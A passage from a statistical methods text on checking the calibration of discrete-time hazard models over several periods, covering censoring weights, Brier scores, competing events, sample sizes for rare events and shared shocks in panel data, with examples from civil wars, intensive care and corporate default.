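A hazard covers one period, but many decisions depend on the risk over several. A bank that lends for five years, for example, needs the borrower's risk of default over those five years. An analyst can calculate such cumulative risks from one-period hazards, but well-calibrated hazards don't guarantee well-calibrated cumulative risks.

### How hazards and their errors accumulate

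A unit gets through k periods without a transition with probability (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₖ), so the cumulative risk is

R(k) = 1 − Π(1 − hⱼ), with j running from 1 to k.

When hazards are tiny, the risk over several periods is almost equal to their sum, so ten years at an annual hazard of 0.1% give a risk of about 1.0%. With larger hazards, the sum overstates the risk because a unit can make the transition only once.

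In the running example, the model predicted a hazard of 14% for the top group, but war broke out in 7.3% of that group's rows. Suppose for now that a country keeps the same hazard every year.

| Horizon | Risk at 14% a year | Risk at 7.3% a year | Difference (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 14% | 7.3% | 7 |
| 5 years | 53% | 32% | 21 |
| 10 years | 78% | 53% | 25 |
| 20 years | 95% | 78% | 17 |

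The error triples within five years and peaks after about nine. It then shrinks because both risks approach 100%. Sampling uncertainty grows in the same way. The 95% interval for the top group's hazard is 4.9% to 10.9%, which gives an interval of 22% to 44% for its five-year risk.

Errors in different years can also cancel. If a model predicts hazards of 2% and then 4% when the true hazards are 4% and then 2%, its two-year risk of 5.9% is exactly right. A check of the two-year risk alone would not detect that both hazards are wrong.

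Competing events require a different formula, because a unit can have the event in period j only if nothing else has removed it earlier. The cumulative risk is the sum over periods of the probability of still being at risk multiplied by the hazard of the event. If patients on ventilators have a daily hazard of 2% for an infection and 10% for all competing events together, their ten-day risk of infection is 12%. One minus the product of the daily probabilities of avoiding infection would give 18%, because it counts patients who die or come off the ventilator as still at risk.

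### Hazards that change with the predictors

Few countries stay in the top group for five years. Most get there during a crisis, and crises usually end. If a country's hazard falls from 7.3% to 5%, 3.5%, 2.5% and 2% over five years, its five-year risk is 19%, compared with 32% if the hazard stays at 7.3%. Even if a model that receives new predictor values every January is perfectly calibrated one year ahead, an analyst who holds the January hazard constant could overestimate the five-year risk.

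*Multi-period corporate default prediction with stochastic covariates* (Duffie, Saita and Wang, 2007) gives a real example. Its main predictor is a firm's "distance to default", which measures how far the firm's assets exceed its debts, in standard deviations of annual asset growth. In January 2001 Xerox had a distance of 0.95, against an estimated long-run target of 4.4. Because firms tend to move back towards their targets, the model predicted that Xerox's default hazard would fall over the following years. By 2004 the distance had risen to 3.7 and the predicted hazards were far lower.

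Calculating risk over several periods requires the whole distribution of future predictor values, not just their expected values. Suppose a country's hazard next year will be either 1% or 9%, with equal probability. Its expected hazard is 5%, but inserting the expected predictor values into the model gives the average of the two logits, which corresponds to a hazard of 3.1%. Using the expected hazard for every year causes an error in the opposite direction. If the hazard is equally likely to be 1% in all of the next five years or 9% in all of them, the five-year risk is 21%, slightly less than the 23% that a constant 5% would give. Duffie and colleagues point out that these two effects don't cancel.

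### Three ways to predict several periods ahead

Duffie and colleagues fit one model of how default depends on the predictors and another to forecast the predictors, then combine the two to get a risk for any horizon. Because some predictors are common to all firms, this also gives the probability that several firms default together. The drawback is that the forecasting model may also be wrong. Orth (2011), in *Multi-period credit default prediction with time-varying covariates*, objects that analysts must either estimate many parameters or simplify heavily, and notes that Duffie and colleagues use only four predictors.

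Fitting a separate model for each horizon avoids having to forecast the predictors. One regression relates today's predictors to the hazard one month ahead, another to the hazard two months ahead, and so on. The cumulative risk is one minus the product of the resulting survival probabilities. A five-year risk in monthly steps needs 60 sets of coefficients, which is a lot to estimate from a few hundred events. Duan, Sun and Wang (2012) take a similar approach in *Multiperiod corporate default prediction*, modeling hazards for different future periods. They report predictions that are very accurate at short horizons and somewhat less accurate at longer horizons.

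Landmarking restarts follow-up at set times, called landmarks. At each landmark, the analyst takes the units still at risk, records their current predictor values, and fits a model of their later outcomes. The coefficients therefore reflect how predictors usually change after the landmark. If most crises pass, a crisis gets a smaller coefficient in a five-year model than in a one-year model. Heyard and colleagues used each day of ventilation as a landmark, with its own predictors and coefficients, to predict infection two days later.

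Orth's own method is close to landmarking. It treats every month as a new starting point but estimates a single set of coefficients, with a formula for how the predictors' influence fades over time. He compared it with separate models for each horizon, using data on 3,575 North American firms. At five years, its accuracy ratio (the AUC rescaled to run from −1 to 1) was 0.744, compared with 0.734 for the separate models. The difference is small but statistically significant, and Orth attributes it to his method having fewer parameters.

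However, this comparison concerns only ranking. Orth doesn't test calibration, on the grounds that lenders can and usually do recalibrate afterwards. But lenders need to know whether the five-year risks are wrong before they can correct them. The overlapping durations would also make a calibration test look far more precise than it is. Orth's data contain 498 defaults, but because a new duration starts for each firm every month, the same defaults end 18,914 durations.

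Simple summaries of past values may work about as well as a model of the predictors. Sweeting, Barrett and colleagues (2016), in *The use of repeated blood pressure measures for cardiovascular risk prediction*, followed about 13,000 people with up to four blood pressure readings each. Averaging a person's readings so far gave modestly better discrimination and calibration than using the first reading alone. More complex methods, including a joint model of blood pressure and disease, added little. Blood pressure varies around a fairly stable level, so this may not apply to predictors that change abruptly, such as whether there is a political crisis.

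A panel with only 60 wars probably has too few events to estimate a separate model for each horizon. Landmarking with shared coefficients is easier to estimate, but analysts who want to know how risk would change under a particular economic forecast still need a model that links future predictors to future hazards.

### Correct on average and wrong for every unit

A hazard model can pass every pooled check and still give badly wrong long-run risks for individual units. Suppose 500 units have a hazard of 10% a year and 500 have 2%, and the model gives both groups the same predictions. The units with the higher hazard leave the risk set faster, so the event rate among the remaining units falls.

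| Year | At risk, hazard 10% | At risk, hazard 2% | Event rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 6.0% |
| 5 | 328 | 461 | 5.3% |
| 10 | 194 | 417 | 4.5% |

Over the ten years, the event occurs in about 5.3% of at-risk rows. A model that always predicts 5.3% therefore matches the pooled rate, and its decile plot has a single point on the diagonal. A check by year would show that the prediction is too low in year one and too high in year ten. The model gives every unit a ten-year risk of about 42%, but the true risk is 65% for half of the units and 18% for the other half.

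Adding a separate intercept for each year fixes the yearly rates but not the individual risks. The model would then predict 6.0% in year one, 4.5% in year ten and the correct pooled rate in every year between. Its ten-year risk would be 41.7%, exactly the average of the two true risks. It would pass a pooled calibration check at any horizon, but its ten-year risk would still be more than 20 percentage points off for every unit. Only a comparison within each type could reveal this, and for that the analyst needs a variable that distinguishes them. (Such unobserved differences are also a common cause of miscalibration.)

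A simulation by Austin, Harrell and van Klaveren (2020), in *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI) for survival models*, produced a similar result. An increase of one standard deviation in a predictor doubled the hazard for half of the simulated people and had no effect for the other half. Austin and colleagues fitted a model that assumed the same effect for everyone, but on average its calibration curves were still close to the diagonal where most predictions lay.

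*Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (Haider, Hoehn and colleagues, 2018) describes 128 patients with advanced stomach cancer, whose median survival was 11 months. A model using each patient's characteristics predicted a median survival of 20.2 months for one patient and 2.6 months for another, and both died close to the predicted time. Two selected patients can't establish that the model is accurate in general, but they show how poorly a group's median may predict one patient's survival.

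### Why censoring matters for cumulative risks

Suppose 1,000 units each have a hazard of 10% a year, and an analyst wants to check a model that predicts this hazard correctly. In the first year 100 units have the event. Then 300 of the remaining 900 leave observation for unrelated reasons. In the second year 60 of the other 600 have the event.

The hazards are easy to check. The event rate is 100/1,000 in year one and 60/600 in year two, or 10% in both years. Censoring removed future events and non-events from the second year's rows in the same proportion. No correction is necessary as long as censoring is uninformative, meaning here that units with the same predicted hazard are equally likely to have the event whether or not they stay under observation.

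Heyard and colleagues also conclude that calibration measures for hazards need no correction for censoring. They argue that censoring lowers the observed frequencies and the estimated hazards by a similar amount. They couldn't test this because their validation data had no censoring. The example also shows that uninformative censoring need not lower either quantity.

Censoring can still affect the pooled result if the model is wrong, because it changes the mix of rows. If a fifth of the remaining units in the two-type example left at random each year, early years would make up a larger share of the rows and the pooled event rate would be 5.6%. The constant forecast of 5.3% would then look slightly too low.

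Cumulative risks are harder to check, because nobody knows whether the 300 censored units had the event in year two. The true two-year risk is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. Counting the censored units as having no event gives 160/1,000 = 16%, and leaving them out gives 160/700 = 23%.

Inverse-probability-of-censoring weights solve this problem by using the units that remain to represent those that were censored. Let G(t) be the probability that a unit has not been censored before period t. Here G(1) is 1 and G(2) is 600/900, or two thirds. A unit with an event in period t gets the weight 1/G(t). A unit that reaches the horizon without an event gets 1 divided by G at the horizon, and a unit censored before the horizon gets 0.

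| Outcome | Units | Weight | Weighted count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event in year 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Censored after year 1 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Event in year 2 | 60 | 1.5 | 90 |
| No event in either year | 540 | 1.5 | 810 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 1,000 |

The weighted risk is 190/1,000, or 19%, which is the correct value. Analysts usually estimate G with the Kaplan–Meier method, which multiplies the shares of units that remain from one period to the next. The simplest version uses one G for all units, so it can fail if high-risk countries drop out of the data sooner than low-risk ones. In that case, the weights have to depend on the predictors.

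### The prediction error curve

With these weights, one can calculate a Brier score for any horizon t. Let Rᵢ(t) be a unit's predicted cumulative risk, let Yᵢ(t) be 1 if it has had the event by t and 0 otherwise, and let wᵢ(t) be its weight. The time-dependent Brier score for n units is

BS(t) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ(t)·(Rᵢ(t) − Yᵢ(t))².

Plotting BS(t) against t gives the prediction error curve. For rare events, the curve normally rises with the horizon, even for a perfect model, because the uncertainty term grows as the average risk approaches 50%. Heyard and colleagues therefore compare a model's curve with that of a null model, which has an intercept for each period but no predictors. The proportional reduction in error at each horizon corresponds to the Brier skill score.

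This reduction can be much larger at long horizons because persistent differences between units add up over time. In the two-type example, a model using each unit's true hazard would score only 3% lower than the null model at one year (0.0548 against 0.0564), but 23% lower at ten years (0.188 against 0.243).

The curve is hard to calculate when predictors change over time and there are competing events. A patient's 20-day risk of infection depends on the hazards for all 20 days, but a patient who dies on day 8 has no measurements after that. Heyard and colleagues use the last recorded values for the missing days, and describe the problem as unresolved.

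The integrated Brier score summarises the curve in one number, but researchers define it differently. One version is the plain average of BS(t) up to the last horizon. Heyard and colleagues instead weight each period's score by the estimated probability that the event happens in that period and add up the results. These weights sum to the overall risk of the event, so if only 4% of units ever have the event, the integrated score can't exceed 4% of the highest point on the curve and is small even for a poor model. Integrated scores are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same data with the same definition.

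### Calibration curves at a fixed horizon

The simplest calibration plot for a five-year risk is a decile plot with one predicted risk per unit. Each group's observed risk is estimated with the Kaplan–Meier method, which accounts for censoring. Sweeting and colleagues draw such plots for risk from a chosen starting time, using only people still at risk then.

Austin and colleagues replace the groups with a smooth curve in three steps:

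1. Calculate each unit's predicted risk by the horizon and put it on the complementary log-log scale.
2. Fit a flexible survival model to the validation data, with this transformed risk as the only predictor.
3. Use the fitted model to estimate the actual risk by the horizon for each predicted risk, and plot one against the other.

They tested the flexible model both as a Cox model with a smooth curve for the predictor and as a more general hazard regression. When the model under evaluation was correct, both versions produced calibration curves close to the diagonal on average, even with 60% of people censored. But with samples of 500, individual curves varied considerably where there were few predictions.

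There are other ways to handle censoring. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) includes a logistic calibration curve, fitted with censoring weights to people not censored by the horizon. *Using temporal recalibration to improve the calibration of risk prediction models* uses pseudo-values, which replace each unit's outcome with its contribution to the overall Kaplan–Meier estimate. In the example with 1,000 units, a unit censored after year one has a pseudo-value of 0.10, which is its risk in the unobserved year. The analyst can then smooth the pseudo-values against the predicted risks as if there were no censoring.

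Austin and colleagues summarise a calibration curve with the integrated calibration index (ICI), the average absolute difference between the predicted risk and the curve across all units. They also report the median (E50) and 90th percentile (E90) of these differences. If the ten observed rates in the running example are used as the curve, the one-year ICI is 0.95 percentage points and E50 is 0.37. E50 does not reflect the 6.7-point error in the top group, so for rare events it should be shown with a plot.

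How well calibrated a model appears can depend heavily on the horizon. In another of their simulations, Austin and colleagues fitted a model that left out a curved effect of the predictor. With samples of 1,000 and the Cox version of the curve, the ICI was 0.026 at the time by which 10% of people had had the event, 0.071 at the median event time and 0.042 at the time by which 90% had had it.

### Student dropout at three horizons

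da Silva, Eicher and Longo (2026), in *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics*, report calibration at several horizons for real data. They used 32,593 course enrolments at the Open University in Britain, 22.7% of which ended in withdrawal. Five models predicted weekly hazards from each student's continuing activity, and nine others predicted the whole course of risk from the first four weeks. For weeks 10, 20 and 30, da Silva and colleagues grouped students by predicted cumulative risk and calculated the average absolute gap between predicted and observed risk, with censoring weights.

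| Model | Gap at week 10 | Gap at week 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five weekly hazard models (range) | 0.089 to 0.098 | 0.123 to 0.149 |
| Random survival forest, first four weeks | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| XGBoost accelerated failure time model, first four weeks | 0.124 | 0.218 |

The weekly models' gaps grow with the horizon, as expected if errors in the hazards accumulate. But the XGBoost model's gap also grows, and that model doesn't build its risks from weekly hazards, so accumulation may not be the only cause. Da Silva and colleagues describe the weekly models' risks as numerically coherent with observed dropout. That description seems too favorable, since the average error is at least 9 percentage points by week 10 and fewer than a quarter of students withdrew during the whole course.

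The weekly models' cumulative risks are also not forecasts made at the start of the course, because the risk for week 30 uses each student's activity up to week 30. A student who was active in week 29 had not yet withdrawn, so the activity data also contain information about the outcome. A fair test of 30-week forecasts would fix a starting week, use only information available by then and apply one of the three methods above to the following weeks.

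Da Silva and colleagues also tried giving the rarer outcome more weight when fitting the weekly models, which increased the gap at week 10 to between 0.24 and 0.30. Such weighting raises every predicted weekly hazard, and the errors accumulate, so the predicted risk over ten weeks is far too high.

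## Validation with few events: simulations and hospital infection models

A single validation dataset gives one estimate of a model's calibration slope, and with few events that estimate could be far from the true slope. A simulation can show how far, because the researcher sets the true hazards and can repeat the validation many times. Berger and Schmid ran such a simulation for discrete-time hazards. They also validated models of pneumonia in intensive care, as did Heyard and colleagues. In that setting, competing events such as death are far more common than pneumonia.

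### Two hazards for competing events

Suppose 100 patients are on ventilators. On the first day, 2 catch pneumonia and 10 others die. On the second day, 2 of the remaining 88 catch pneumonia. The cause-specific hazard on day two is 2/88, or 2.3%, because its denominator includes only living patients who have not had pneumonia. The subdistribution hazard is 2/98, or 2.0%, because its denominator also includes the 10 patients who died.

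A doctor whose patient is still on a ventilator needs the cause-specific hazard. The subdistribution hazard has the advantage of giving the cumulative risk directly, without a separate model of death. Here the share of patients infected by the end of day two is 1 − (1 − 2/100)(1 − 2/98) = 4%. Heyard and colleagues use cause-specific hazards, and Berger and Schmid use subdistribution hazards.

### A simulation with correct models

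Berger and Schmid simulated data with four predictors, one event of interest and one competing event. They created 27 scenarios by varying the number of periods (5, 10 or 15), the amount of censoring (weak, medium or strong) and the probability of the event of interest (three levels). They ran each scenario 100 times, each time drawing 5,000 units, fitting a model to half of them and checking it on the other half. The fitted model always had the correct form, so any apparent miscalibration came from estimation error or chance in the validation data.

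With five periods, the estimated intercepts and slopes averaged very close to 0 and 1. The intercepts varied more when events were rarer, while heavier censoring made little difference. The three likelihood-ratio tests rarely rejected at the 5% level. With strong censoring and the lowest event rate, the test of the overall level never rejected in 100 replications. Even perfect predictions should lead to about five rejections, so this test may reject too rarely in that scenario.

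Berger and Schmid interpret a negative joint intercept as a sign that the predicted hazards are too high. This interpretation is reliable only when the slope is 1. In one of their datasets, the joint intercept was −0.084 and the slope was 0.957, so a predicted hazard of 2% was too low and should have been about 2.2%.

The tests failed in one scenario, which combined 15 periods, strong censoring and the lowest event rate. About half of the joint tests and half of the slope tests rejected models that had the correct form. Berger and Schmid attribute this to a lack of late events. In most of the training and validation samples, fewer than four events of interest occurred after period 10.

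They don't explain the mechanism, but the structure of the model suggests one. Each period has its own intercept. If a period has no events in the training sample, its estimated intercept heads towards minus infinity, and the model predicts a hazard of practically zero for everyone. A single event in the same period of the validation sample is then almost impossible under the model. Flattening the slope makes such an event less improbable, which improves the likelihood and leads the slope test to reject. Shifting all the logits by a constant barely helps, which would explain why the test of the overall level did not fail in the same way.

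Such mismatches are likely when late events are this scarce. If the training and validation samples each have two expected events, spread evenly over periods 11 to 14, there is about a two-thirds chance that at least one period has an event in validation but none in training. An analyst can avoid the problem by merging late periods, fitting a smooth curve for time instead of separate intercepts, or ending the evaluation while events are still occurring.

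Every model in the simulation had the correct form, so the simulation measured false alarms but not the ability to detect a bad model. Its lowest event rate was also not very low for a validation study. With five periods, about 10% of units had the event of interest, or roughly 250 in each validation sample.

### One hospital's pneumonia data, split 100 times

Berger and Schmid then used data on 1,876 patients from five intensive care units in one university hospital, collected over 18 months. Of these patients, 158 developed pneumonia, 1,695 died or went home without it, and 23 were censored. There were 61 possible event times, with fewer than three infections on any day after day 20, so they fitted a smooth curve for time. They randomly split the patients into 1,500 for training and 376 for validation, and repeated the split 100 times.

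On average the joint intercept was a little below 0 and the slope a little below 1. Most of the tests did not detect miscalibration, and Berger and Schmid conclude that the model is well calibrated. The support for this is weaker than 100 splits would suggest, partly because each validation sample had only about 32 infections. The standard error of the calibration intercept was therefore about 0.18, so a model that predicted 40% too many infections would pass the test of the overall level about half the time. The splits are also not independent evidence, because they all reuse the same 158 infections from one hospital.

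### Recalibration with several possible events

Heyard and colleagues used a more demanding test, because their validation patients came from a later period. They trained on 5,123 stays in 32 French intensive care units between 1997 and 2015, and validated on 534 stays from 2015 to 2017. On each day a patient could stay on the ventilator, catch *Pseudomonas* pneumonia or have one of the three competing events.

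A multinomial logit model handles all five outcomes at once. It gives each event r its own weighted sum of predictors, ηᵣ, and compares the probability of that event with the probability λ₀ of staying on the ventilator:

ln(λᵣ/λ₀) = ηᵣ.

The recalibration model adds an intercept and a slope for each event:

ln(λᵣ/λ₀) = aᵣ + bᵣηᵣ.

The full version also includes the weighted sums for the other events, whose coefficients should be zero. Heyard and colleagues fix these coefficients at zero when estimating the slopes. When estimating the intercepts, they also fix bᵣ at 1, so aᵣ is a calibration intercept rather than an intercept estimated jointly with the slope. A joint test of the four intercepts and four slopes has eight degrees of freedom.

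Each intercept describes an event relative to staying on the ventilator, not relative to all other outcomes together. If a model underestimates every event, it overestimates λ₀, the probability of staying, and all the intercepts are positive. When patients stay on the ventilator on most days, recalibration changes λ₀ little, so e^(aᵣ) is close to the ratio of the actual hazard to the predicted one.

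### What 22 infections can show

Heyard and colleagues compared three models over days 5 to 21 of ventilation. The simplest used the same predictors and coefficients every day. In the other two, these changed over the stay, and the most complex also selected predictors separately for each event. The table gives the results for the simplest model. The last two columns show the integrated prediction error, multiplied by 100, for this model and for a model without predictors.

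| Event | Number | Slope (95% interval) | Intercept (95% interval) | Error, model | Error, no predictors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death | 115 | 0.97 (0.79 to 1.16) | 0.39 (0.20 to 0.58) | 1.815 | 2.188 |
| Off the ventilator | 287 | 0.90 (0.71 to 1.09) | 0.15 (0.03 to 0.27) | 8.932 | 10.134 |
| Other pneumonia | 70 | 1.12 (0.69 to 1.55) | 0.55 (0.31 to 0.79) | 0.853 | 0.877 |
| *Pseudomonas* pneumonia | 22 | 0.69 (0.02 to 1.36) | 0.07 (−0.35 to 0.49) | 0.088 | 0.089 |

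The predicted probabilities of death had about the right spread but were too low overall. The intercept of 0.39 means that the odds of dying rather than staying on the ventilator were about 1.5 times as high as predicted, with an interval from 1.2 to 1.8. The model must have predicted roughly 80 deaths where 115 occurred. Chance does not plausibly explain a gap that large, and a hospital using these predictions would underestimate deaths.

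For *Pseudomonas* pneumonia, the event the models were built to predict, the intercept of 0.07 is the closest to zero in the table, but its interval is compatible with a true infection rate from 0.7 to 1.6 times the predicted rate. Overfitting is only one possible explanation for the slope of 0.69, although a slope this low usually suggests it. The slope's interval runs from predictions with almost no information about risk to predictions that are too bunched together. The other two models had slopes of 0.55 and 0.69, and the intervals are too wide for that difference to justify choosing one over the other.

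The integrated errors of 0.088 and 0.089 differ by about 1%, compared with a 17% reduction for death. Each error has an interval from about 0.02 to 0.16. These intervals don't show whether the predictors help, because both models were evaluated on the same 22 infections and much of the uncertainty is shared. An interval for the difference between the errors would be more informative, though with so few infections it might still include zero.

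Heyard and colleagues blame the low daily number of infections for the poor discrimination of all three models. For the simplest model, a weighted average of the daily AUCs was 0.58, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.76. The small number of events explains the wide interval but not the low estimate, since chance could equally have made the estimate too high. The estimate may be low by chance or because the model ranks patients badly.

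The joint test rejected all three models (p < 0.0001). Separate tests gave clear evidence against the intercepts but none against the slopes. This result mainly reflects the more common events, so it does not show that the predictions for *Pseudomonas* pneumonia were too low or that their spread was right.

### Event rate or number of events?

The infection occurred on a small share of days, and only 22 patients had it. *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (2025) separates these two kinds of rarity by simulation, using records of mental health visits in which 0.92% of patients later attempted suicide. The simulations, which Minus (2023) describes in detail in *Evaluation of Prediction Performance Metrics in the Rare Event Setting*, varied the training data from 5,000 to 1 million patients and the event rate from 0.46% to 1.84%. Minus estimated each model's performance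 by ten-fold cross-validation and compared the estimate with the model's performance on 1 million other patients.

The reliability of the estimated AUC depended on the number of events. For example, 50,000 patients with an event rate of 0.92% and 100,000 with a rate of 0.46% both include about 460 events, and the confidence intervals for the AUC performed about equally well in such pairs. The bias was close to zero with 1,000 events. The reliability of the estimated sensitivity, the share of events that the model flags, also depended on the number of events, while that of specificity, the share of non-events that it leaves unflagged, depended on the number of non-events.

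Minus found that, with the same number of patients, errors in the Brier score were larger when events were more common. But much of this difference comes from measuring error in absolute rather than relative terms. For E rare events in N rows, the Brier score is roughly E/N and its standard error roughly √E/N, so the relative error is about 1/√E, whatever the event rate. In the running example, with 60 wars, it is about 13%.

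The suicide study did not examine the calibration intercept or slope, but *External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021) did, in simulations with 50 to 800 expected events. For a given number of events, the slope was estimated more precisely when the outcome was rarer, probably because the sample then contained more non-events. A low event rate is therefore not an obstacle in itself. A calibration check would work at least as well with 60 wars in 30,000 country-years as with 60 wars in 3,000, provided the predictions were equally spread out.

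### How many events a validation needs

The usual rule of thumb for external validation is at least 100 events. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) tested six published models on samples of different sizes drawn from a large dataset. They recommended that minimum, and ideally 200 or more events. Others suggest 200 events and 200 non-events for a flexible calibration curve.

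Snell and colleagues show that such rules can fail, because the precision of the slope also depends on how much the predictions vary. If every country has nearly the same predicted hazard, the data contain little information about whether the differences between predictions are too large. When the standard deviation of the predicted logits was only 0.2, the 95% interval for the slope was more than 1 wide even with about 500 events.

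Let E be the number of events and s the standard deviation of the predicted logits, with each row weighted by h̃(1 − h̃), as in the precision of the slope. When events are rare, the 95% interval for the calibration intercept is about 3.92/√E wide, and the interval for the slope is about 3.92/(s√E) wide. The table gives the number of events needed for an interval of a given width, based on these approximations.

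| Measure | Width 0.4 | Width 0.3 | Width 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration intercept | 96 | 171 | 384 |
| Slope, s = 0.5 | 384 | 683 | 1,537 |
| Slope, s = 1 | 96 | 171 | 384 |
| Slope, s = 1.4 | 49 | 87 | 196 |

The approximation matches the simulations by Snell and colleagues. For a rare outcome and a standard deviation of 1, they needed about 100 events for an interval width of 0.4 and at least 400 for a width of 0.2. The approximation also explains why the slope in the running example has a fairly narrow interval, 0.46 to 0.82, with only 60 wars. The predictions range from 0.1% to 14%, so s is about 1.4. In the French data, 115 deaths gave as precise a slope as 287 removals from the ventilator, most likely because the predictions for death varied more.

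The interval for the *Pseudomonas* calibration slope was 1.34 wide. Narrowing it to 0.3, with the same spread of predictions, would require about 440 infections. At the infection rate in the validation data, that many infections would require more than 10,000 intensive-care stays, twice as many as Heyard and colleagues had for fitting the models.

Current guidance replaces the rules of thumb with a sample size calculation for each model. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, ask the analyst to specify the expected event rate, the AUC, the distribution of predictions and the desired width of each confidence interval. Their example is a model that predicts deterioration in patients admitted to hospital with covid-19, 43% of whom deteriorated. Estimating the ratio of observed to expected events with an interval 0.22 wide required 182 events.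 The AUC required 149 events for a width of 0.1, and the calibration slope required 408 for a width of 0.3. The validation therefore needs 408 events, the largest of the three numbers, which means 949 patients.

The required sample size depends on these inputs, which are guesses. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) replaces the single values with probability distributions. For the same covid-19 model, requiring the target width with high probability, and not just on average, raised the sample size from 1,056 to 1,181. The calibration slope again determined the required size.

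When events are rare, other measures can require more events than the slope. In the running example, it would take about 87 wars to estimate the slope with a confidence interval 0.3 wide, but about 310 to estimate the ratio of observed to expected wars as precisely as Riley and colleagues do. This second target may be stricter than necessary. Their interval width of 0.22 corresponds to an error of about 5 percentage points either way when 43% of patients have the event, but only 0.2 points at a base rate of 2%. Many users of conflict forecasts could accept a larger relative error.

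Estimating a calibration curve takes more data than estimating the calibration intercept and slope. Riley and colleagues recommend simulating 100 or 200 validation datasets of the planned size from a perfectly calibrated model, then drawing all the curves on one plot. For the covid-19 model, curves based on 100 events differed by 20 to 25 percentage points over most of the range. With 408 events they differed by 5 to 15 points, and with 918 events by 5 to 10. These figures don't carry over to a model whose predicted hazards are nearly all below 5%, because a difference of 5 points would be larger than almost every prediction. The analyst can still apply the method to such a model by simulating from its own predicted hazards.

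Clinical researchers can sometimes recruit more patients, but researchers studying civil wars can't increase the number of events. Riley and colleagues note that the sample size calculation also works in reverse, giving the expected width of each interval for an existing dataset. With 20 wars in the validation data, an analyst would know in advance to expect an interval about 0.9 wide for the calibration intercept. The analyst could then detect that a model predicts twice as many wars as occur, but probably not that it predicts 20% too many.

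### Few events in the training data

All these calculations treat the model as fixed, but its coefficients were also estimated from a limited number of events, and a different training sample would have produced a different model. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, propose a way to include this uncertainty. They draw many sets of coefficients from the estimated sampling distribution, calculate the slope for each set on the validation data, and add the variance of these slopes to the usual sampling variance.

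This approach was tried on a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack, with 99 deaths in the training data and 95 in the validation data. The calibration slope was 1.13. The usual method gave an interval of 0.91 to 1.34, and including both sources of uncertainty widened it to 0.67 to 1.58. Uncertainty in the model's coefficients accounted for 78% of the slope's total variance but only 12% of the Brier score's. Even with an unlimited validation sample, the slope's interval would still be about 0.8 wide.

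The appropriate interval depends on the decision. The usual interval is enough for a government that will use a published set of coefficients and needs to know how well those coefficients work. The wider interval matters to someone who expects to refit the model every few years, or who wants to know whether this way of building models is reliable. Sadatsafavi and colleagues recommend reporting both.

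## Repeated units, shared shocks and pooled states in panel data

The standard errors and sample sizes above treat every unit-period row as an independent observation. In a panel, each country contributes a row every year, and all countries are exposed to the same shocks in a given year. The repeated rows do little to distort these calculations, but the shared shocks can distort them a lot.

### Why repeated rows can be harmless

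Call y − ĥ the error of a row. Suppose that each predicted hazard is correct given everything known at the start of the period, including the country's own past. Then the expected error is zero whatever happened earlier, so last year's error says nothing about this year's. For two errors e₁ and e₂ of the same country in successive years,

E(e₁e₂) = E[e₁ · E(e₂ | past)] = 0.

The errors are uncorrelated, and the variance of their total is Σĥ(1 − ĥ), as it would be for independent rows. The outcomes can still be related over time. For example, a war may raise the hazard of another war ten years later, as long as the later prediction includes the increase.

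Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, describe a theorem by Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid that turns this into a test. If the forecasts are correct in the sense above, then in large samples

Z = Σξ(y − ĥ) / √Σξ²ĥ(1 − ĥ)

follows a standard normal distribution, for any weights ξ that the analyst could have chosen before seeing the outcomes. With ξ = 1 for every row, it tests the overall level. In the running example Z is (60 − 73.8)/8.2 = −1.7, with a p-value of 0.09, close to the 0.08 from the likelihood-ratio test of the calibration intercept.

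The calibration theorem in Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* depends on forecasts being made one period at a time. The paper contrasts this with a weather forecaster who issues all of the coming year's forecasts on 31 December. That forecaster's errors would be correlated, because later forecasts could not respond to earlier outcomes. Predicting ten years of war hazards from the predictor values of 2001 has the same problem.

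Shumway (2001), in *Forecasting Bankruptcy More Accurately*, estimated bankruptcy hazards with an ordinary logit program. Because each firm supplies many rows, users of such models have argued about whether the program's standard errors are too small. The standard errors are not too small if the hazards are right and firms don't share shocks.

### Lasting differences between units

The argument fails if the model omits lasting differences between countries and the event can recur. A country that has had two wars probably has an above-average hazard. If the model ignores this and predicts 2%, the country's errors will tend to be positive year after year. This is less of a problem when the event can happen only once, because every unit still at risk has had no event. Its past outcomes show only how long it has lasted, and a model with the right hazard for each elapsed period already uses that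 information.

Repeated observations of the same country usually have little effect on the standard error of the overall rate. Suppose half of all countries have a hazard of 1% and half 3%, and the model predicts 2% for all of them. The errors in two rows from the same country then have a correlation of ρ = 0.01²/0.0196, or about 0.005. With m rows per country, the variance of the overall rate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, so with 20 years of data the standard error is about 5% larger than it would be if the rows were independent.

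Repeated rows are more of a problem for high-risk countries, because their hazards can differ by more. Suppose the top group of the running example consisted of 30 countries with ten rows each, 15 with a true hazard of 2.3% and 15 with 12.3%. The standard error of the group's event rate would be about 15% higher than the binomial formula gives.

### Shocks that hit many units at once

The argument doesn't cover two countries in the same year. A financial crisis or the collapse of a superpower can raise the risk of war in dozens of countries at once, and predictions made in January can't account for a shock in June. Even the best possible forecasts will then be too low for many countries in the same year.

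Suppose 150 countries are at risk in each of 20 years, and the model predicts 2% throughout. The true hazard is 2% on average but varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, for instance because it is 1% in half of the years and 3% in the others. The variance of the overall event rate is

0.0195/3,000 + 0.01²/20 = 0.0000065 + 0.0000050.

The first term is the usual binomial variance, and the second comes from chance variation in which years the data cover. Including the second term raises the standard error from 0.26 to 0.34 percentage points. The 3,000 rows with 60 wars therefore estimate the overall rate only about as precisely as 1,700 independent rows with 34 wars would.

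| Data | Standard error, independent rows | Standard error, with yearly shock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years of 600 units | 0.26 | 0.51 |
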